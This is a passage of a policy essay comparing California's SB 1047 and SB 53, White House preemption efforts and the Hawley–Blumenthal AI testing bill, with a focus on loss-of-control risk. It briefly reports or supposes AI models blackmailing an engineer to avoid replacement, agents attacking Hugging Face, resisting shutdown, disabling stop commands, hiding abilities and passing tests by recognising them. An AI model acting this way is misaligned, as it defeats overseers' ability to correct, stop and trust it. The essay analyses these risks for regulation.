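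The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules. Bommasani and his co-authors call for a registry, testing and incident reporting, and want policymakers to look into transparency requirements. Casper and colleagues complain that the article gives regulators no specific role in most of these measures. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether governments should compel companies to produce evidence now. People can take either side on that question without agreeing on the probability of extinction.

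SB 1047 combined process rules, which required test records, audits and incident reports, with a substantive ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Its shutdown requirement was also stricter than anything on Casper and colleagues' list, which would only make companies document whether they had shutdown procedures. By Casper and colleagues' test, a legislature unsure of the evidence could have dropped the ban and kept most of the other rules.

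Their case is weaker for some process rules than for others. Their claim that registering a few extra companies has a negligible cost is plausible, but a yearly audit costs much more. Legislators also can't use process rules to answer some questions, such as whether humanity could recover from a complete loss of control.

### The governor's working group

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to advise on regulation. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford (one of Bommasani's co-authors), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Bommasani was a lead author of the group's final report, which came out in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, quotes the report at length.

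The group recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, as Bommasani and his co-authors had, but it also came close to Casper and colleagues' position. It cited the tobacco industry as a reason to make companies' internal research on risk available to outsiders. It recommended compulsory incident reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users, and suggested protecting employees who report dangers in good faith even if their company has broken no law.

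Some new evidence had appeared by then. The committee described a test in which an AI model learned that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and indicated that it would blackmail him. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The committee mentioned no comparison group that had only a search engine, so the exercise is weak evidence that chatbots add to the risk. Experts still disagreed considerably about the danger from rogue AI, and the committee attributed this disagreement partly to the "small, albeit growing, body of evidence".

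### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute to" a very harmful incident. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in property damage, and must involve a model doing one of these things:

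- "Providing expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The last clause covers loss of control only when it could lead to mass harm. A model that copied itself to an outside computer would not meet the definition unless it could foreseeably contribute to harm on that scale. The definition also leaves out a gradual handover of decisions to AI, because that involves neither a model evading control nor a "single incident".

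The legislature was nevertheless more explicit about loss of control than it had been in 2024. The findings in SB 1047 concentrated on weapons, while those in SB 53 list "loss of control" as a possible catastrophic risk. Legislators can probably put a disputed risk into a law more easily when the duties that depend on it are light.

The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report incidents, but smaller ones can publish a much simpler report when they release a model.

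The law lets each large developer decide what level of risk is serious enough to act on. One company might be persuaded by the research on loss of control and set a low threshold for stopping a release, while another might find the idea far-fetched and set a very high one. Both would comply if they published their thresholds and followed their frameworks. The state doesn't have to choose between experts, and outsiders can compare the companies' positions. But because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise little. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

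SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety who report their company to the Attorney General or a federal authority, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to prove that other experts would agree.

### What changed between the two bills

| Provision | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
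| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million |
| Damage threshold | $500 million | Over $1 billion |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer sets its own standards |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down its models | No requirement |
| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with published risk summaries |
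| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute costs, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the thresholds | State agency issues regulations | State agency advises the legislature |

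The two bills also define reportable incidents differently. Under SB 1047, an incident could qualify if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably not meet that test. It might still be reportable if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A state that wants early evidence about a speculative risk should want reports of harmless escapes, so narrowing this provision was a significant loss.

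Opposition to the bill, as well as evidence, shaped these changes. An earlier version of SB 53 included audits from 2030 and penalties of up to $10 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty to address opponents' concerns. Removing the audits went against the advice of the expert working group, which had stressed independent evaluation. The final maximum penalty of $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

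The revenue threshold also worsened a problem that Newsom had cited as a reason for his veto. The working group warned that thresholds based on company size could miss small developers of powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. CalChamber and two other trade associations made the same objection in 2025, warning of "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". A year earlier CalChamber had publicised Lofgren's complaint about hypothetical risks. These positions are compatible, since a risk can be real without being existential, but the associations were readier to acknowledge the danger when it supported regulating other companies.

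Anthropic supported SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. The company told legislators that the law would formalise what it and many competitors already did, and would stop companies from cutting back on safety and disclosure to compete. If so, the law's main benefit would be to keep companies from weakening these practices, which is hard to observe.

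### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*. Since then the law has required companies to publish their frameworks and risk summaries. These documents are weak evidence of the law's effect, because the largest developers published similar ones before it existed.

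The incident reports could provide newer information, but the public records law does not cover them. From 1 January 2027, the state's emergency services office must produce anonymised summaries of these reports, and the Attorney General must summarise whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by the same date. A count of zero incidents could mean either that the models worked safely or that the definition of an incident was too narrow to include their failures.

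In 2025, New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53 but adds much stronger federal powers. California's first summaries are due in the month the new Congress convenes. A federal statute with a broad preemption clause could override SB 53 and end the state's reporting before California has a second year of figures to compare.

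## The White House case for leaving the risk out

Congress could override SB 53 without replacing it with a federal safety rule, and President Trump has asked for something close to that. His administration wants a single, light national standard for AI, and its policy documents contain almost nothing about existential risk. People who think an AI takeover is possible can still support much of this policy, because most of the arguments for it concern the cost of regulation rather than the size of the risk.

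### Four policy documents

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is mostly about state laws. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Secretary of Commerce to list "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list would lose some federal broadband money. The order also required the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

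The order does not mention loss of control or catastrophe. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national law that should not override some kinds of state law, including child safety rules and rules on a state's own use of AI, but it does not list laws on catastrophic risk among these exceptions. The Commerce list must also include laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which could become grounds for challenging a disclosure law like SB 53.

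An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told S&P Global (2025) that "only Congress can actually enact" a single standard. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which its existing powers would override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

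On 20 March 2026 the White House (2026) sent Congress its legislative framework, which CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes as a non-binding list of recommendations. Its only point on frontier models is that national security agencies should be able to understand what the models can do and should plan for "any associated national security considerations". It does not mention loss of control, catastrophe or extinction. It also says that Congress should not create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". That would leave existing agencies to write any rule on how companies train dangerous models, and none has clear power to do so.

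Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, deals with frontier models more directly. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow releases.

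This order does not mention loss of control either. Its tests could still identify some models that pose that risk, since an AI system would probably need to be good at hacking to escape to outside computers. But they could miss a model that was mainly good at designing pathogens.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. This limits what officials can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. The voluntary scheme is also hard for outsiders to judge. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it.

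On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the process. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Such hacking by a model would be a loss of control, although IANS does not report that the accord uses that term or mentions extinction.

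The accord isn't legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out, but its signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### The "hoax" posts

Two weeks before he signed the accord, Trump denied that the risk existed. On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", according to NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity*. He compared the alleged hoax to the investigation into his first campaign's ties with Russia, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he blamed a conspiracy for efforts to limit AI.

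A hoax requires people to spread a story they know is false, which is hard to reconcile with anonymous surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 10%. The accord's controls against unintended hacking would also make little sense if AI systems never acted against their makers' wishes. Defenders of the better case for leaving the risk out of legislation accept that it may be real, but argue that the probabilities are too unreliable to legislate on or that a federal law would do more harm than good.

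### The Senate's 2024 roadmap

Democrats have left the risk out of legislative plans too. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine forums on AI, one of them partly about "doomsday scenarios". He and three other senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted Congress to work towards spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and development. They asked committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy on it. They also asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release. They proposed no specific duty on developers to prevent a catastrophe.

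Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that a long list of proposals could not take the place of enforceable law. Her group worries more about corporate power and surveillance than about extinction. Some senators also wanted more attention to extreme risks. A month earlier, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King had proposed federal oversight of the most powerful models to stop them from helping with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks.

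In the roadmap's defence, committees write most laws, and it makes sense to define a danger before regulating it. But a committee that waits for experts to agree on the probability of catastrophe may wait indefinitely.

### Compliance costs

Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that a patchwork of state AI laws stifles businesses. He cites a study that projected Colorado's 2024 law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in output. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. As an example of conflicting rules, he said some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

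These examples have little to do with catastrophic risk. The Colorado law concerned discrimination by algorithms, and the state replaced it with a lighter one in May 2026. A safety law can be much narrower. SB 53, for example, puts its main duties only on large developers, which can afford to train frontier models and so can presumably afford to report accidents. The patchwork argument is a good reason to prefer one federal safety law to fifty state laws, but it isn't a reason to have no safety law.

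CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035.

Of this, $39 billion would come from cheaper contracts. Wagener starts from a CCIA finding that workers who use AI are 15% more productive on average. He reasons that if uniform rules raised AI use in professional services by 20%, productivity would rise by 3%, saving 3% of the $1.3 trillion the government expects to spend on such services. The calculation works only if 20% means that 20 more workers in every hundred would use AI. If it means a 20% increase in the current number of users, the saving is much smaller. It would be about $10 billion if 26.4% of workers in these firms now use AI, which was the share across the whole workforce in late 2024.

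The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener takes a forecast from Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a study by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035. He multiplies this by projected GDP and by the share of GDP that the government usually collects in taxes. For 2035 the calculation is:

$43,936 billion × 1.5% × 17.3% ≈ $114 billion

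Adding up the ten years gives the total of $561 billion. But Arnon compares an economy with AI to one without it, and his formula doesn't include state regulation. Wagener attributes the whole 1.5% to preemption, which implicitly assumes that state laws would otherwise wipe out everything AI adds to the economy for a decade. If they wiped out a tenth of it, the extra revenue from preemption would be about $56 billion. CCIA's total for preemption is also larger than Arnon's own "very preliminary" estimate for AI itself, which is that it could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years.

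Wagener's estimate had also more than doubled in six months. He had published a lower one in May, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), using different assumptions:

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Savings on contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra GDP | About $120 billion every year | Rising to $659 billion in 2035 |
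| Extra tax revenue | Up to $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | $600 billion |

Neither estimate includes a value for the harm that state laws might prevent. The estimates also don't show what a law on catastrophic risk would cost, because the 131 state laws that Wagener counts for 2025 cover AI of every kind.

Even a law that cost $600 billion could be worth it. Federal agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $13 million. At that rate, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4,400 trillion, so cutting the chance of extinction by about one in 7,000 would justify the law's cost. It is harder to show that any particular law would reduce the risk by that much.

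### Competition with China

In Executive Order 14365, Trump described the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". When he signed the accord, he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." If American rules slow American companies, a Chinese company might build the most powerful systems first, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Someone who fears extinction could accept this argument, since a dangerous technology is probably safer with the more careful developer.

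However, winning the race helps only if the winner can control what it has built, because a misaligned superintelligence would be just as dangerous if an American company built it. The strength of the argument also depends on how much a rule would slow companies down. A ban that bound only American companies could cost them their lead, and a month of testing might matter if that lead were only a few weeks, but reporting accidents would hardly delay them.

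Trump also claimed that President Xi Jinping had promised not to stand in AI's way. The day before, according to NDTV, China's minister of state security had warned that AI endangered national security. He was mainly concerned about foreign powers using it against China, so his warning is weak evidence that Beijing would restrict its own developers.

### Rules that protect large companies

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. He meant that the company was using safety rules to hold back smaller competitors. A large company can afford an annual audit more easily than a start-up can, and an agency that relies on the largest developers for expertise may come to protect them.

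Congress can avoid much of this by exempting small developers, as California did, although small developers can also build dangerous models. Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google back a trade group that fights state AI laws, which they would have less reason to do if safety rules mainly helped the biggest companies. Anthropic fits Sacks's theory better, since it supported a California law that would formalise what it already did.

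Licences are the most open to regulatory capture, because an agency can keep a new company out of the market by refusing one. A duty to publish a safety plan is much harder to use to keep a competitor out. Voluntary schemes can also favour established companies. Under Executive Order 14409, frontier developers may help the government choose which partners get early access to their models.

### Present harms

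In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors argued that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from harms that companies already cause, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Representative Zoe Lofgren made a similar objection to SB 1047. Gebru and Bender want stricter regulation than the White House does, but its framework also focuses on present problems, such as scams and the sexual exploitation of children.

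Congress can legislate on both present and catastrophic harms, and state and federal governments can divide the work. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, wants states to handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But Congress has limited time, and one issue can be traded for another. Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that in June the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for federal laws on children's online safety, digital replicas and age verification. Under that deal, Congress would have dealt with present harms, but states could have lost their power to deal with catastrophic ones.

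### Existing law

The White House framework favours regulation through existing agencies and industry-led standards. Executive Order 14409 also requires the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing hacking and fraud laws. Prosecutors don't need a new statute to charge someone who uses a chatbot to steal from a bank's customers.

These laws work less well for loss of control. Hacking statutes generally require that someone acted knowingly or intentionally, and when an AI agent breaks into a company's systems during a test, nobody may have intended it. Victims could sue a careless developer for damages, but only after the harm, and no court could compensate anyone for extinction. The framework would also weaken existing law by stopping states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models to break the law.

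### The 99–1 vote

Before Trump issued any of these documents, the Senate had rejected a proposal to preempt state AI laws without setting a federal safety rule. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The bill went to the Senate under reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with little connection to the budget. After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns, Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium more closely to broadband funding. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the moratorium, argued that his revised text probably put the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme at stake, not just $500 million of new money.

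The moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles, according to a Public Citizen count cited in Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn briefly agreed on a five-year version with more exceptions, but Blackburn withdrew her support because she thought it would still leave children and artists without enough protection. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

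This margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once it was clear the provision would fail, and by December he again supported a moratorium, S&P Global reports. The vote is good evidence that senators did not want to block state laws without offering federal protection in return, but weak evidence that they were worried about catastrophic risk.

### Whether preemption is neutral

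A member of Congress who doesn't know whether existential risk from AI is real might prefer to leave it out of federal law. That choice is fairly neutral while states can still act, because California's SB 53 stays in force and other states can pass stronger laws. But if Congress bars states from regulating AI development and adds no federal rule, almost no public body will have clear power to make developers take precautions. The effect will be the same as if Congress had decided that the risk does not justify mandatory precautions.

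The White House's opposition to Fiefia's 2026 Utah bill, HB 286, suggests how little regulation the administration would accept. The bill would have given large developers duties much like those in SB 53. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

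The framework gives a serious reason for taking this power from the states. AI development crosses state lines and affects national security, and California can in effect set rules for a company whose customers are mostly elsewhere. States would keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws, so some lawsuits against developers could continue. But if catastrophic risk is a national problem, that is a reason for a federal rule. Hung (2026) recommends that the federal government and the states share the work.

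Some supporters of preemption want it only for a limited time. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to override certain state laws while it develops a lasting national framework. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, would freeze state AI laws for three years, which Fiefia calls "a lifetime in AI". A temporary freeze could also make a federal safety law less likely. Companies want a national standard largely because state laws differ, so once Congress suspends those laws, they have less reason to accept federal duties in exchange for a standard.

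The freeze would also come as states may be about to do more. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress, now that Democrats have taken full control of six more state governments. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether industry would accept audits, incident reporting or whistleblower protections in exchange for preemption. Such a bargain would give developers a single set of rules, and Congress would at least have to decide which precautions to require.

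## The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) to find out how large the risk from AI is. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to cooperate with tests at the Department of Energy. The department would then help Congress determine whether such systems could "pose existential threats to humanity". Unlike the 2022 study law, the bill would have researchers produce new evidence, using material that companies could not legally withhold.

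### What the bill would require

The bill text published by the U.S. Congress covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Secretary of Energy could change this threshold only with a joint resolution of Congress, which the President could veto, so it may go out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed for training each year, a system that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would take only 5 × 10^25 in three years and fall outside the bill.

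The threshold does not depend on a company's size. A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in commerce. Unlike California's SB 53, S. 2938 would hold a start-up that substantially modified a very large open model to the same duties as the company that trained it.

Every covered developer would have to take part in the programme and give the Secretary, on request, the information needed to run it. This could include the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves). With the weights, testers could retrain a model to see whether it had been hiding an ability, which is very hard to do through a chat window. But a foreign government would also want the weights, and the bill has no rules on how the department must protect what it collects.

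Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these two duties. "Deploy" means giving someone access outside the developer's custody, so a company could still use a new model internally.

The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. At the minimum, a year of violations would cost $365 million, which would ruin a start-up but is less than 1% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year. The bill does not specify who would impose the fine or how a developer could appeal.

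The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its testers would attack each system as skilled criminals might, estimate how likely it is to cause "adverse AI incidents", and report the results to developers. They would also assess whether AI could reach superintelligence. If that seemed likely, the department would have to draw up options for government control, "including potential nationalization".

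The bill provides no new money for any of this, as Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025) points out. It also sets no separate start date for developers' duties. Read literally, it would require them to take part in the programme from the day of enactment, though the programme might not exist until three months later.

The Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, then update it at least once a year. If the department used its full 90 days to set up, it would have about nine months to test systems and write the plan. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", and outline continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. Even a Secretary who found very little danger would apparently have to recommend a licensing scheme. The bill would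 be more neutral if it allowed the Secretary to conclude that no licences were necessary.

The bill's sunset clause ends the programme after seven years but does not mention the duty to take part or the bar on deployment. Read literally, the bill would then prevent anyone from lawfully releasing a covered system once the programme had closed. A court would presumably reject that reading, but Congress could avoid the problem by ending the duty and the bar on the same date as the programme.

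### What counts as loss of control

The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as any one of seven listed kinds of behaviour. The list is broad enough to cover both of the following hypothetical cases. In one, an AI agent told to pay a company's invoices pays one twice because of a bug. In the other, an engineer orders an agent to stop, but it disables the stop command and keeps running.

| Behaviour listed in the bill | Double payment | Disabled stop command |
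|---|---|---|
| Acts contrary to its instructions or programming | Yes | Yes |
| Deviates from rules set by designers or operators | Probably | Yes |
| Alters rules or safety constraints without permission | No | Yes |
| Operates beyond its intended scope | Arguably | Yes |
| Pursues goals its makers did not intend | No | Probably |
| Subverts oversight or shutdown | No | Yes |
| Otherwise acts unpredictably and harms humanity | No | Only if it harms people |

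Both cases meet the bill's definition of loss of control, although the first is an ordinary software error that an accountant could correct in a few minutes.

This breadth would affect what the department measures, though it would not make a company liable for every bug, because the bill has no penalty for causing an incident. Suppose testers give two models 1,000 tasks each. Model A makes 120 harmless mistakes and resists shutdown twice, while Model B makes 40 harmless mistakes and resists shutdown 20 times. Model A's "loss-of-control" rate is 12.2% and Model B's is 6%, so Model B looks about twice as safe even though it resists shutdown ten times as often. The department could avoid this by reporting each kind of behaviour separately, but the bill does not require it to.

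"Scheming behavior" is a more useful category. It means deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding abilities or trying to bypass a shutdown mechanism, so it would not include an invoice error.

Another type of adverse incident is "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Because of the "and", a company could argue that an incident must erode all three. The sponsors more likely meant any one of them, since they described civil liberties and labour markets as separate concerns when they introduced the bill.

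Under the bill's definition, an artificial superintelligence must work independently for long periods on broad objectives, match or exceed human performance in most domains, and have the potential to improve itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control", posing unprecedented risks to humanity. A system that could easily be modified to meet all three conditions also qualifies. The definition therefore excludes a system that outperforms every scientist but is certain to stay under control, and it could include a dangerous system that only matches human ability. This matters little because the bill uses the term only to direct research.

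The bill does not define "existential", so the department's answer to Congress might depend on whether it counted permanent disempowerment or, like the 2022 act, only extinction.

### Taking part without passing

The bill sets no passing score, so a developer that took part in the testing and supplied what the Secretary requested could deploy its system whatever the results. Even if a model resisted shutdown in half of the department's trials, its developer could still sell it.

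Some press accounts described the bill as much stronger than it is. It contains no procedure for clearance or approval, but Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the fine would apply to each day a tool operated "without government clearance", and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* described "testing and approval before deployment". Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* reported more accurately that developers could not deploy until they had complied with the programme's requirements.

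Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) also wrongly says that the department could nationalise the technology if it thought adverse events were likely enough. The department would only develop "proposed options", and Congress would have to pass another law to carry one out. The magazine's earlier article described this provision correctly.

Reason reports that Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". This overstates the department's formal power, but the department could still hold up a release without refusing it, because the bill does not define "participate" or limit how long the department may take. The Secretary could keep requesting more data, or count a six-month test as part of participating.

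The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a covered model, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This is much closer to a licence than S. 2938 is, but companies would have a better idea of how long they might have to wait. Hawley and Blumenthal could add a similar deadline without giving the department any power to refuse.

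### What testing could settle

Compulsory tests would be most useful where experts disagree about how AI systems behave when people try to stop them. Some researchers Field surveyed thought people could always switch AI off. They would have good reason to reconsider if leading models disabled their stop commands unprompted during routine office work, and if more capable models did so more often. Pessimists should lower their estimates of the risk if resistance became rarer as models improved and if skilled attackers with the weights could not bring it back.

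How far a result should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it would be if the danger were real. In Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the danger is real ÷ chance of the result if it is not)

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that future systems will widely resist human control at 1%, and a pessimist puts it at 50%. A test then produces a result that both consider five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The sceptic's estimate should rise to about 5% and the pessimist's to about 83%. After a total of five such independent results, their estimates should be about 97% and over 99.9%, so their original disagreement would hardly matter.

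These numbers are invented, and the two people would have to agree on what each result meant. A sceptic who thinks a test is too artificial may consider the result equally likely whether or not the risk is real, so he would have no reason to change his estimate. The two would then argue about the design of the test. The department could reduce this problem by asking experts from both sides how much each possible result would change their estimates before each round of tests begins.

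Clean test results also can't rule out a rare fault. If a fault never appears in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, the fault could still occur in nearly one task in a thousand. A company whose agents did a million tasks a day might then see almost a thousand faults a day.

A model could also pass because it recognised that it was being tested. The department would have to look for scheming, but a model that schemed well enough would look the same as a safe one. AP quotes Nat Purser, now at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, as saying that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is less clear why they act as they do. Her institute supports compulsory audits, so she evidently does not think this makes testing pointless.

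No test on an existing model can show whether humanity could recover from losing control of AI, or whether people will gradually hand their decisions to systems that never disobey. Tests can inform forecasts somewhat more easily. If the department ran the same tests on each new generation of models for seven years, it could measure whether dangerous behaviour was becoming more common. That trend would be better evidence than one set of results, but it could change when a new kind of system appeared.

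Secrecy might limit the effect of the department's findings. The bill provides for classified testing and does not require the department to publish results. Developers would get reports on their systems, and Congress would get the yearly plan. Biologists changed their minds about gene splicing partly because they could examine the experiments. If AI researchers could not see the department's data, the tests might inform some members of Congress without narrowing the scientific dispute. A requirement to publish an unclassified summary, like the one Congress set for the Pentagon's steering committee, would help.

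### Supporters and critics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to everyone on Earth. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by a member of its governance team, calls the bill "an exciting step". The author likes the disclosure before deployment, the focus on loss of control and the reference to nationalisation, which suggests that the senators take superintelligence seriously.

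The author also has two reservations. The plan for permanent oversight would not have to cover other countries, although a superintelligence built abroad would be just as dangerous. Developers would not have to disclose anything before they trained a model or used it internally, even though the model could already be dangerous at those stages.

The Secretary might have more power over training than this suggests. The Secretary could request information from any covered developer, and the definition includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run". But a covered system is one that "was trained" above the threshold, so a company could argue that an unfinished model does not count. If the sponsors want the department to see models during training, they should write that into the bill.

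In a 2026 article, the libertarian magazine Reason objects that companies would spend time and money on compliance that they could otherwise use to keep America's lead in AI. It adds that fewer people will try to advance the technology if the government can take any company whose product is too good. The second objection depends on the mistake about nationalisation, although investors might still be uneasy about a department ordered to plan for it. The first is stronger, because the bill sets no limit on delays. With a 30-day limit, the burden would be fairly small for a company that spends months training each model.

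A deeper objection is that the testing programme would grow into regulation. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog on industrial security, concedes that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers, but calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become active regulation. MIRI expects something similar and welcomes it, listing among the bill's benefits a precedent for "imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development". Members who want only research should take this prediction seriously, because a critic and a supporter both make it. They would still vote on each further step, since the Secretary's recommendations would have no legal force until Congress acted on them.

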